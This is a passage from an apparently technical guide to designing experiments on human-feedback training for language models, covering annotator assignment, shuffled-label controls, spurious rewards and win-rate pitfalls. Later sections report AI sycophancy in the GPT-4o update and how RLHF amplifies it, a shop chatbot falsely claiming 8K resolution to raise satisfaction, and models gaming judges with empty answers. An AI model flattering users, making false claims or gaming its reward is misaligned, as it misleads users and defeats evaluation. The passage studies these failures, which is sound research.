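Random assignment doesn't show which part of a method caused its effect. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, workers in the adversarial groups earned a bonus for every question that fooled the model, and these bonuses could double their pay. The researchers also discarded all the work of anyone who got at least 20% of their checked questions wrong. Valid adversarial questions are probably harder to write, so this rule may have removed more people from the adversarial groups and made the groups less comparable.

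Their experiment changed the questions, so it measured the effect of the whole method. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to changing only the labels. The researchers randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of one task, in which each person labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In every version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers trained ten BERT models on the labels from each version and tested them on new tweets, using labels from all five versions combined. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.

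| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
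| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The layout of the screens changed the share of positive labels by up to 7.4 points and the accuracy of the trained models by up to 3.0 points. No layout was best overall. Asking about offensive language first, on separate screens, gave the best models for offensive language and the worst for hate speech. Models did no better when the test labels were collected with the same layout as their training labels, whereas a matching format seemed to help the reward models in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

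Both experiments show that random assignment is practical with hundreds of annotators, and that the way people do a task can change the resulting model. The effects would probably differ in size for preference training, because choosing between two responses is a different task from labelling a tweet, and none of these models learned to write responses. But a developer can apply Kern and colleagues' design directly by collecting one set of response pairs, randomly assigning annotators to methods, and having the whole set labelled with each method.

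### Clustering by annotator

Labels from the same annotator are not independent, because each annotator has habits. One may favour long responses, and another may mark down any factual slip. The formula for several verdicts on one prompt also works here, with annotators in place of prompts. Suppose 20 annotators give 300 labels each, and any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. The 6,000 labels then estimate an average about as precisely as $6{,}000 / (1 + 299 \times 0.05)$, or about 376, independent labels. More labels from the same people would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent labels can never exceed $20/0.05$, or 400. If 200 people gave 30 labels each, the 6,000 labels would be as precise as about 2,450 independent ones.

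This applies to averages over the labels, such as how often annotators preferred the longer response. A model trained on 6,000 labels still learns from 6,000 different pairs, so the data are more useful for training than 376 pairs would be. But the model also learns the tastes of those 20 people. Repeating the training with new seeds won't show how much this matters, because every run uses the same people's labels.

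One way to measure how much the choice of annotators matters is to split each arm's annotators at random into, say, four groups of five and train a model on each group's labels. If the four models from one arm differ as much as the two arms do, the apparent gain could easily come from who happened to be in each arm. Each of these models has only a quarter of the data, so they will probably vary somewhat more than models trained on everyone's labels. It is better to recruit many annotators from the start and limit how many labels each one gives. In Kern and colleagues' study, each person labelled about 49 tweets on average, and the statistical tests allowed for clustering.

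### Separate groups or a crossover

In a crossover design, every annotator uses both methods in random order. An annotator who always favours long responses does so with both methods, so this bias largely cancels out in the comparison.

Suppose 40 people give 300 labels each, again with a correlation of 0.05, and the developer wants to know whether the new method makes people choose the longer response more often. If 20 people use each method and choose the longer response about half the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference between methods is about ±7 percentage points. If all 40 people use both methods, for 150 labels each, the margin is less than ±2 points, provided the new method affects everyone equally. If it changes some people's choices much more than others', the margin will be wider, but usually still narrower than with separate groups.

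If the same annotators use both methods, there is a risk of carry-over, where using one method changes how they later use the other. After a week with a checklist, an annotator may keep looking for the same faults when casting simple votes. The new method would then improve the old method's labels, and the measured difference between the methods would shrink.

Fatigue is another problem. In the study by Kern and colleagues, annotators called 59.0% of tweets offensive when they did that task first and 54.4% when they did it after labelling every tweet for hate speech. They also reported less hate speech when that task came second. The researchers suggest that tired annotators may have done worse on the second batch. Randomizing the order spreads ordinary fatigue evenly between methods, but it can't remove carry-over that affects one order more than the other.

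If carry-over seems likely, the developer can decide in advance to analyse only the labels each person gave with their first method. The analysis is then an ordinary comparison of separate groups, with half the data. A crossover suits small changes of format, such as switching from a choice to a slider. Separate groups are safer for testing guidelines or checklists, which people can't easily forget.

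### Gains from random rewards

Even if a study assigns annotators at random and uses the same responses in every arm, the trained model may improve for reasons unrelated to the labels' content. The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a model's answer is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced that check with several worse ones, including one that rewarded each response at random with a probability of one half. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

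| What training rewarded | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random responses | 21.4 |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 |

The model had solved 49.4% of the problems before training. A developer who tried only the random rewards, without knowing they were random, might have reported a large success. For Llama and OLMo2 models, random rewards brought little or no improvement, and some got worse.

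Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards have an effect because of clipping, a safeguard that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to each problem, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and makes the rest less likely. Without clipping, the changes from random rewards should cancel on average. But with a clipping limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, or from 0.01 to only 0.012. Over many updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

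Qwen tends to write Python code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

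Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They argue that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable but provides no useful signal of its own. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom reinforce one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found gains for Llama, but only on two types of task, which suggests the match between model and task matters.

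Others attribute the gain to memorization. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, and on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards helped consistently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that a contaminated model trained with spurious rewards got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions, as expected if it were retrieving stored answers.

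Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems too. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. The earlier version gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs, and the later one gained 13.7. With a different set of responses, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. These differences must come from the models, since nothing else changed between them. Results also varied enormously between runs. Where the average gain was 4.5 points, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

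Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their gains from baselines that were too low. The *Spurious Rewards* team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore reflect ability that the usual prompt failed to bring out.

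As of late 2026, there is no agreed explanation, and several of these causes could be acting together. With correct rewards, the model probably learned something different from what it learned with random ones, since its use of code first rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words. Subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 therefore doesn't show that correct rewards contributed only 7.7 points. The random arm shows how much improvement was possible without any information about which answers were correct.

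### What a shuffled-label control would show

For preference data, the equivalent control is an arm that trains on the same prompts and responses with the labels randomly reassigned. In simple A/B data, a coin toss decides which response in each pair counts as preferred. The developer then compares the starting model and both arms against the same opponent. If the starting model wins 50% of the time, the arm with random labels 53% and the arm with real labels 61%, the labels account for 8 of the 11 points gained. The other 3 came from something else in the data or training.

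Two arms that differ only in their labels can share one shuffled arm, but if the new method also changes the responses, each set of responses needs its own shuffled arm.

In theory, DPO should gain nothing from shuffled labels. If $u$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and each response in a pair is equally likely to count as the winner, the expected loss on that pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u)$$

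The expected loss is smallest at $u = 0$, where training starts, and rises from 0.693 there to 0.813 at $u = 1$. The formula from Pan and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. With random labels, preferred and rejected responses have the same distribution, so the ratio of the two distributions is 1 and the best model is the reference model.

DPO also has no equivalent of GRPO's clipping, and it trains on a fixed set of responses instead of generating new ones during training. Mathematics benchmarks have single right answers that a model may have memorized, which is less of a concern for win rates on open-ended prompts. So there is little reason to expect a 21-point gain from shuffled preference labels.

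A shuffled arm can still improve, most obviously if training begins with a supervised step. In the text-span study, the models trained on edits first learned to imitate the rewritten responses. If the labels were shuffled before that step, the model would imitate a random response from each pair, and it would improve if even the worse responses were better than its usual ones. A shuffled arm can also get worse, because a model that sees the same pairs several times may memorize their random labels. The real labels would then look more valuable than they are, so the comparison should include the starting model.

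The effect of shuffling the labels is harder to predict in classic RLHF. A reward model fitted to shuffled labels still gives the same response the same score every time, rather than a random one. If it has learned by accident to favor responses with semicolons, the language model can learn to write semicolons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, similarly distinguishes random errors, which mostly slow learning, from systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit. A developer using a reward model should therefore shuffle the labels several times, fit a new reward model each time, and expect the results to vary.

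### How to build the control

The shuffle should remove the information in the labels and change as little else as possible. If several people judged each pair, their votes should stay together, because shuffling individual votes would make unanimous pairs look controversial. In a test of HelpSteer3, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore shuffled whole records instead of single votes.

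If the original labels were scores, the developer can shuffle them among the responses to the same prompt. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shuffled the extra weight that its training method gives to preferred responses. In each of four combinations of model and dataset, the real labels increased the model's preference for the responses people liked by more than any of ten shuffles did. If the labels carried no information, they would beat all ten shuffles by chance about 9% of the time in one combination, and far less often in all four. But this test doesn't show that the model's own responses improved.

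Shuffling the labels at random also removes simple patterns, such as a tendency to favor longer responses. A model trained on the real labels may therefore beat one trained on shuffled labels only because it learned to write more. To check, the developer can shuffle the labels in a way that keeps the share of pairs in which the longer response wins, or train another model on labels that always favor the longer response.

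Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, used several controls of this kind. They trained a small model on a teacher's choices between two ordinary words and found that its coding improved. The model solved 51.2% of coding problems when trained on the real choices, 46.2% with shuffled choices, 45.9% with a stricter shuffle that also preserved word counts and prompt difficulty, and 46.7% with the untrained model's own choices. Because the three controls gave similar results, it is much more likely that the teacher's choices caused the gain. The experiment used imitation instead of preference pairs, but the same controls would work for preference pairs.

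The arm trained on shuffled labels needs the same number of runs and the same tuning as the others, but its best version has to be picked without using the real labels. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) used 251,334 human moral judgements to change how models represent moral concepts. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this lowered the success rate of attacks that try to elicit harmful answers by 11.45 points, compared with 2.34 points in the shuffled arm. But the researchers chose the shuffled arm's best checkpoint by comparing the model's representations with the real judgements, so the control wasn't free of label information. Taking the final checkpoint in every arm would have avoided this.

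In the same study, DPO on the same judgements raised the attack success rate by 11.41 points. So even when labels clearly cause an effect, its direction can depend on the training method.

The control should also change only the labels. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize hospital stays, using pairs in which one summary had far fewer apparent errors than the other. Their control used random pairs with random labels, so their method's advantage over it could come from the choice of pairs, from which summary was labeled better, or from both. Keeping the selected pairs and shuffling only which summary is labeled better would separate the two effects.

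Methods that train a model on data it generates need a different control, which trains the model on its own unselected responses. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that make a model's responses more consistent, using 108 models that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviours. For some of those behaviours, much of the reduction also appeared when the models trained on their own unselected responses. If a feedback method relies on rewriting, a similar share of its gain could come from training the model on its own text.

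### Partly wrong labels and weaker labellers

A developer can also reverse only some of the labels and see how quickly the model gets worse. Cho and colleagues did this with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, measuring how often the trained model ranked the human-preferred response higher.

| Labels reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
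| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 20% of the labels at random had almost no effect, but reversing 10% according to length removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Two labelling methods with the same accuracy can therefore train very different models, and a difference of several points in accuracy can leave the trained models equally good.

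*RA-DPO* (2026), a study of sexism detection, found that real disagreement between annotators can be just as harmless. Replacing each pair's label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator changed 17% of the labels in one arm. The trained Llama model's score fell by 1.7 points and the Qwen model's by 0.4. For a task like this, paying several people to label each pair may bring little improvement.

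Labels from OPT-125M, a very small model, even gave a slightly higher win rate under DPO than human labels did. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* first trained OPT-125M on human judgements for 30% of the data, then used it to label the other 70%. The comparison arm used human labels for that same 70%. A small model may learn only the broad patterns in human judgements and apply them more consistently than people do, which could make its labels easier to learn from.

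That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Each result comes from a single training run, and a reward model judged the outputs. The arms also started from different models, because each first had supervised training on the responses its own labeller preferred. The strongest results came from keeping only the pairs on which the small model was most confident, or giving them more weight, which changes the selection or weighting of pairs as well as the labels. A fairer test would start both arms from the same model, use the same pairs and weights, and include a shuffled arm. It could show whether the small model's labels were better or the supervised step had hidden the difference.

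### Whether the gain carries over to other models

Labels that improve one model may do little for another. Shao and colleagues tested ten models from three families and found that models in the same family usually responded alike to each type of reward, while different families often did not. Two published training methods that work without full answer keys also helped Qwen models far more consistently than models from the other two families. A developer who can afford to test two models will therefore usually learn more from two families than from two sizes of one family.

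Label noise also affects model families differently. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Comparing two labelling methods on Qwen alone could easily miss a difference in label quality that would matter for Llama.

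Size matters too. The moral-judgement study by Li and colleagues tested one method on three sizes of Qwen3 and on a model from OpenAI.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 14.7% | 11.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.5% | 13.3% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 19.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.0 |

Results on the smallest model correctly indicated that the method would help the larger ones, but not by how much. The gain shrank as model size increased, partly because the larger models had fewer failures to fix. The ranking of methods can also change with size. In Li's study of training methods, SimPO went from worst to best as the models got larger.

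These cases suggest that small experiments are most useful for rejecting bad ideas and predicting the direction of an effect within one model family. They are less reliable for predicting how large the effect will be, especially if the method works by fixing mistakes that larger models seldom make. Testing three model sizes is much better than testing two, because it shows whether the gain is growing, shrinking or roughly stable.

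Measuring that trend precisely takes a lot of data. The difference between the gains on two models has twice the variance of either gain, so detecting that a gain has halved takes about eight times as much data per model as detecting the original gain. Most studies will therefore be able to show that a method helps several models, but not how quickly the benefit declines.

The developer also has to decide whether to reuse the existing labels or collect new ones. Training a larger model on the existing labels requires no new labelling, but it tests only that dataset. The responses came from a smaller model and contain its mistakes, which the larger model may not make. Someone who adopts the method would collect new responses from the larger model, and annotators may find those harder to tell apart. A fact-checking tool could then become more useful, because the remaining errors are harder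 to spot, while a simple vote could become less informative. To find out, the developer needs at least a small new round of labelling with both methods on the larger model's responses.

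## Whether a higher win rate means a better model

Even a gain that comes from the labels can leave users worse off, because people sometimes prefer answers that aren't good for them. If a feedback method teaches a model to flatter people, they may vote for the flattery and raise the win rate. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

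OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. The new model generally did well on offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

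The rollout finished on April 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". OpenAI published no comparison with a model that had every change except the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data mattered.

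Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering reply, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the correction 0.4 points ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) investigated the release for the New York Times. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, the new version did best in A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that testers worried about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the doubts of people who had examined the model closely.

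### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a small bias in the votes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$, and the reward model scores every agreeing response $\Delta$ higher than every correction. The ideal solution to RLHF, from which DPO is derived, multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$:

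$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If annotators prefer the agreeing response 52.5% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives a $\Delta$ of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal solution would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to about 40%. Real training usually stops short of that solution. Even if it reached that solution, a judge with the same slight bias would prefer the new model to the old one only about 50.5% of the time on these prompts, so a doubling of sycophancy would look like a tiny improvement.

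Shapira and colleagues also checked whether public reward models have this bias. For each question in which the user was mistaken, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

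They suspect that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may favor answers that agree with it. They didn't test this, but it would apply to thumbs votes and to any other method that uses ordinary users as annotators.

An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart emoji from users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts, respectively, than the version with a weight of 0. Their helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher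 weight. Too much weight on hearts could also lead a model to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so it amounts to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, which affected far more conversations than that.

### Winning with empty answers

A model can also win more comparisons while losing general ability. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which compared active selection, where an algorithm chooses the pairs to label, with choosing pairs at random. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model in training writes the responses. Both methods used the same prompts, the same number of labels and 625 training steps, with three seeds per setting. The judges ranged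 from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to GPT-5. The judge that labelled the training pairs apparently also measured the win rate against the starting model. Seven standard benchmarks measured general ability.

Active selection had no consistent advantage over random choice. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and active selection in 10. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round of labelling and training. The table shows some of the results for training a model to be harmless.

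| Model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver (a safety reward model) | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |

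Oh and colleagues report that models trained with DeBERTa often had win rates above 90% while their benchmark scores fell by more than 10 points. The averages are harder to interpret because individual runs can differ widely. For Llama with random choice, the spread implies that one of the three runs won only about 29% of the time, and that run may have lost the most ability. Qwen's results are more consistent, with a win rate near 98% and a benchmark loss of about 5 points.

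The clearest failure was a Gemma run with the Beaver judge. By step 500, the model gave empty answers to all 16 sample prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%. An empty answer can't be harmful, so a judge that scores only harmfulness may well rate it higher.

Active selection did help with Gemma on this task. Gemma's average benchmark score hardly changed with active selection, but fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points with random choice, depending on the judge, mainly because some runs collapsed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile models. But on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, some runs collapsed with active selection too. Across all 27 combinations, the average benchmark score fell by 9 points or more in six combinations with random choice and three with active selection, a difference that chance could easily produce.

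### Why another study found large gains

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about choosing pairs of answers. They had 30 models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a large Qwen model judged which was better. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each rule's pairs. The table shows the judge's scores for the selected answers, from 1 to 5, and the trained model's average gain in points.

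| Selection rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain on four tests | Gain without AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Two probably excellent answers (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
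| Qwen3 32B always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

Much of the gain from large gaps came from AlpacaEval 2.0, the only one of the four tests based on win rates, but the rules that favor large gaps also did best on the other three. The reported gains are probably a little high. Over five seeds, DRTS gained an average of 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, still more than twice the gain from random choice.

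The last row shows that even these gains are weak evidence of good annotation. The rule in that row used no judge and assumed the larger model's answer was better. It had the highest average gain, although its pairs were much worse than random ones for training a separate reward model.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
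|---|---|---|
| Training | Online DPO, with new responses during training | Offline DPO on a finished dataset |
| Responses | From the model in training | From 30 other models |
| Selection | Uncertain prompts, then the largest gap as estimated by the model in training | The largest gap as predicted by a separate reward model |
| Comparison | Random pairs | Random pairs, other simple rules and earlier active methods |
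| Measures | Win rate from the training judge, seven benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2.0, three other tests, reward-model accuracy |

The most important difference between the studies is probably where the responses came from. Both studies looked for pairs with a large gap in quality, but one small model's answers to the same prompt are likely to be too similar to provide many such pairs. When Melikidze and colleagues used only their 15 largest models, their results got much worse. When they used the five largest and five smallest, their results stayed close to those from the full set of models.

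How the gap is estimated may matter too. Oh and colleagues used the reward implied by DPO, $\beta\log\rho(y)$. This reward is zero for every response when training starts, so at first it can't rank them. Melikidze and colleagues instead built their predictor on a reward model that was already good.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties, rather than pairs with large gaps, are the most informative to label when fitting a reward model. Consistent with this, the uncertain comparisons chosen by InfoMax trained slightly better reward models than random pairs did. However, they trained worse chat models, so the best rule for choosing pairs depends on how the developer will use the data.

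Running online DPO twice with the same large-gap rule, once with responses from the model in training and once with responses from many models, would show how much the source of the responses matters. For now, the evidence supports choosing pairs by predicted gap when the available responses vary widely in quality and the developer can predict the gap well.

### Choosing other measures in advance

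A developer who looks for side effects only after seeing the win rate can easily choose tests that make the new method look good. A better approach is to list the measures, and the largest acceptable loss on each, before training. The list should include any faults that the feedback method might reward. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, but had not included it in its release tests.

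A small test will miss most losses, so finding no significant loss is not enough. Suppose the developer will accept a loss of up to 2 points in factual accuracy. If the new arm scores 0.5 points lower with a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 1.5. The measured loss isn't significant, but the true loss could still be more than 2 points. The new method should pass only if the whole interval is above −2.

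Showing that a new method is harmless takes many questions. If two equally good models get different results on 10% of questions, the developer needs about 2,600 questions for a 90% chance of passing, before allowing for variation between training runs. If a harmless method has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent measures, it will pass all five only 59% of the time. A few well-chosen measures with large tests are therefore better than dozens with small tests.

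To measure factual accuracy, the developer can ask the model questions with known answers and have people check the claims in its longer responses against sources. It helps to count wrong answers and refusals separately, since a model can avoid errors by answering less often.

The developer should test general ability in areas that the feedback didn't target, such as mathematics, coding and reading. They should also report every training run, because an average can hide one that collapsed. Someone should read a sample of responses too, which would have revealed Gemma's empty answers immediately.

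Measuring sycophancy requires at least two tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already gave weight to a user's wrong suggestion when it came with the question, but they mostly kept their answer when the user objected afterwards without giving a reason. Every post-trained model gave in to these objections more often than the pretrained model it came from. A new feedback method could change one of these behaviours and not the other.

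The share of answers that change can also mislead, because it depends on how confident the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues measure how far the model's own answer is ahead of the suggested one, in log-odds, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A suggestion that removes 2.5 changes the answer of a model with a lead of 2 but not of a model with a lead of 3, even though it influences both equally. The test should also include users who correctly point out a mistake, because a model that never changes its answer isn't useful either.

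Safety tests should count both harmful answers and needless refusals. Without the second count, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Training on user feedback can instead make a model refuse too rarely. Han, Chen and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals because users rarely gave them hearts.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that judgements made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, demonstrated this with a simulated shop, in which a language model played customers who needed a product with a particular feature. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product and up to 1 for buying a suitable one cheaply. When a chatbot was trained on feedback given straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose but their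 average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the chatbot was trained on feedback given after customers learned how the purchase had turned out, both satisfaction and the average score rose.

A developer with real users can randomly assign them to the old or new model and ask a week later whether its advice worked. Return visits are easier to count but much less informative, since people may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

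### What the list can miss

No list of measures will cover every fault. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o release acknowledges that its "evals won't catch everything". It therefore helps to add open-ended testing by people who don't know which arm they are using, and to decide beforehand how to handle their objections, for example by delaying the release until someone has designed a test for the specific problem. An incomplete list is still useful. A sycophancy test might well have caught the problem with GPT-4o, and it would have cost far less than a failed release.

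Win rate also measures something that users value. Han, Chen and colleagues found that users whose first-day feedback had a 10 percentage point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return. But people care about tone. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later made ChatGPT's tone warmer again because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

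So it makes sense to keep win rate as the main measure and treat the others as conditions that a new feedback method must meet. This is consistent with Zhang and Ranganath's argument for win rate, which concerns only what preference data can show. If a method raises the win rate from 50% to 56% but lowers factual accuracy by 4 points, the developer should report both results and explain why the trade is worthwhile before calling the model better.

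## An experiment that could settle the question

The text-span study could not separate the gain due to its annotators from the gain due to a model rewriting its own answers, but a larger experiment with a few extra arms could. The experiment described here is hypothetical, and its costs and noise levels are assumptions unless a source is named. As in the original study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers difficult questions about documents. The developer wants to know whether training on marked passages produces a better model than training on A/B choices.

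### Six arms from two groups of annotators

Llama answers each of 300 questions twice. One group of annotators chooses the better response in each pair. A second group follows the procedure of CH-Wang and colleagues on the same pairs, marking passages they like or dislike and ticking reasons before they choose. Six arms use these labels in different ways.

| Arm | Training data |
|---|---|
| A/B choices | 300 pairs, with the winner chosen by the first group |
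| Span labels | The same 300 pairs, where the response with fewer disliked passages wins |
| Full span method | The same 600 responses, each paired with a rewrite that Llama based on the marks |
| Unguided rewriting | The same 600 responses, each paired with a rewrite that Llama made without any marks |
| Shuffled labels | The same 300 pairs, with a coin toss deciding the winner |
| Larger A/B | The 300 A/B choices and 130 more from the same annotators |

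When two responses have equally many disliked passages, the annotator's own choice breaks the tie. The rule ignores liked passages because annotators marked only about one for every two responses in the original study.

Unguided rewriting has to match the full method in everything except the marks. Llama gets the same instructions, including the one to fix formatting errors, and makes the same number of edits to each response, but it has to find the faults itself.

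The size of the larger A/B arm depends on what marking costs. At $25 an hour, a 419-second A/B choice costs $2.91 and a 455-second marking session costs $3.16. Assuming that designing the checklist and software adds $1 per pair, 300 marked pairs cost about $1,250, which would pay for 430 A/B choices. Without the design cost, the larger arm would have only 326 choices and would hardly differ from the ordinary A/B arm.

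Five comparisons between arms answer the questions that a single win rate leaves open.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Full span method against A/B choices | Does the whole method train a better model? |
| Span labels against A/B choices | Are the labels themselves better? |
| Full span method against unguided rewriting | Do the annotators' marks improve the rewriting? |
| A/B choices against shuffled labels | Do 300 choices teach the model anything? |
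| Full span method against larger A/B | Is marking the better use of the same money? |

The comparison with shuffled labels also checks the experiment itself. If a model trained on 300 real choices is no better than one trained on 300 random labels, the experiment probably can't reveal a difference between two kinds of label either.

### The plan

The developer should preregister the experiment, which means filing a dated plan before collecting any data. Preregistration is routine in medicine and increasingly common in psychology. For natural language processing (NLP), *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to answer in advance, such as what the hypothesis is and how to measure and analyse the outcome. In the experience of van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, who wrote the paper, this adds little work.

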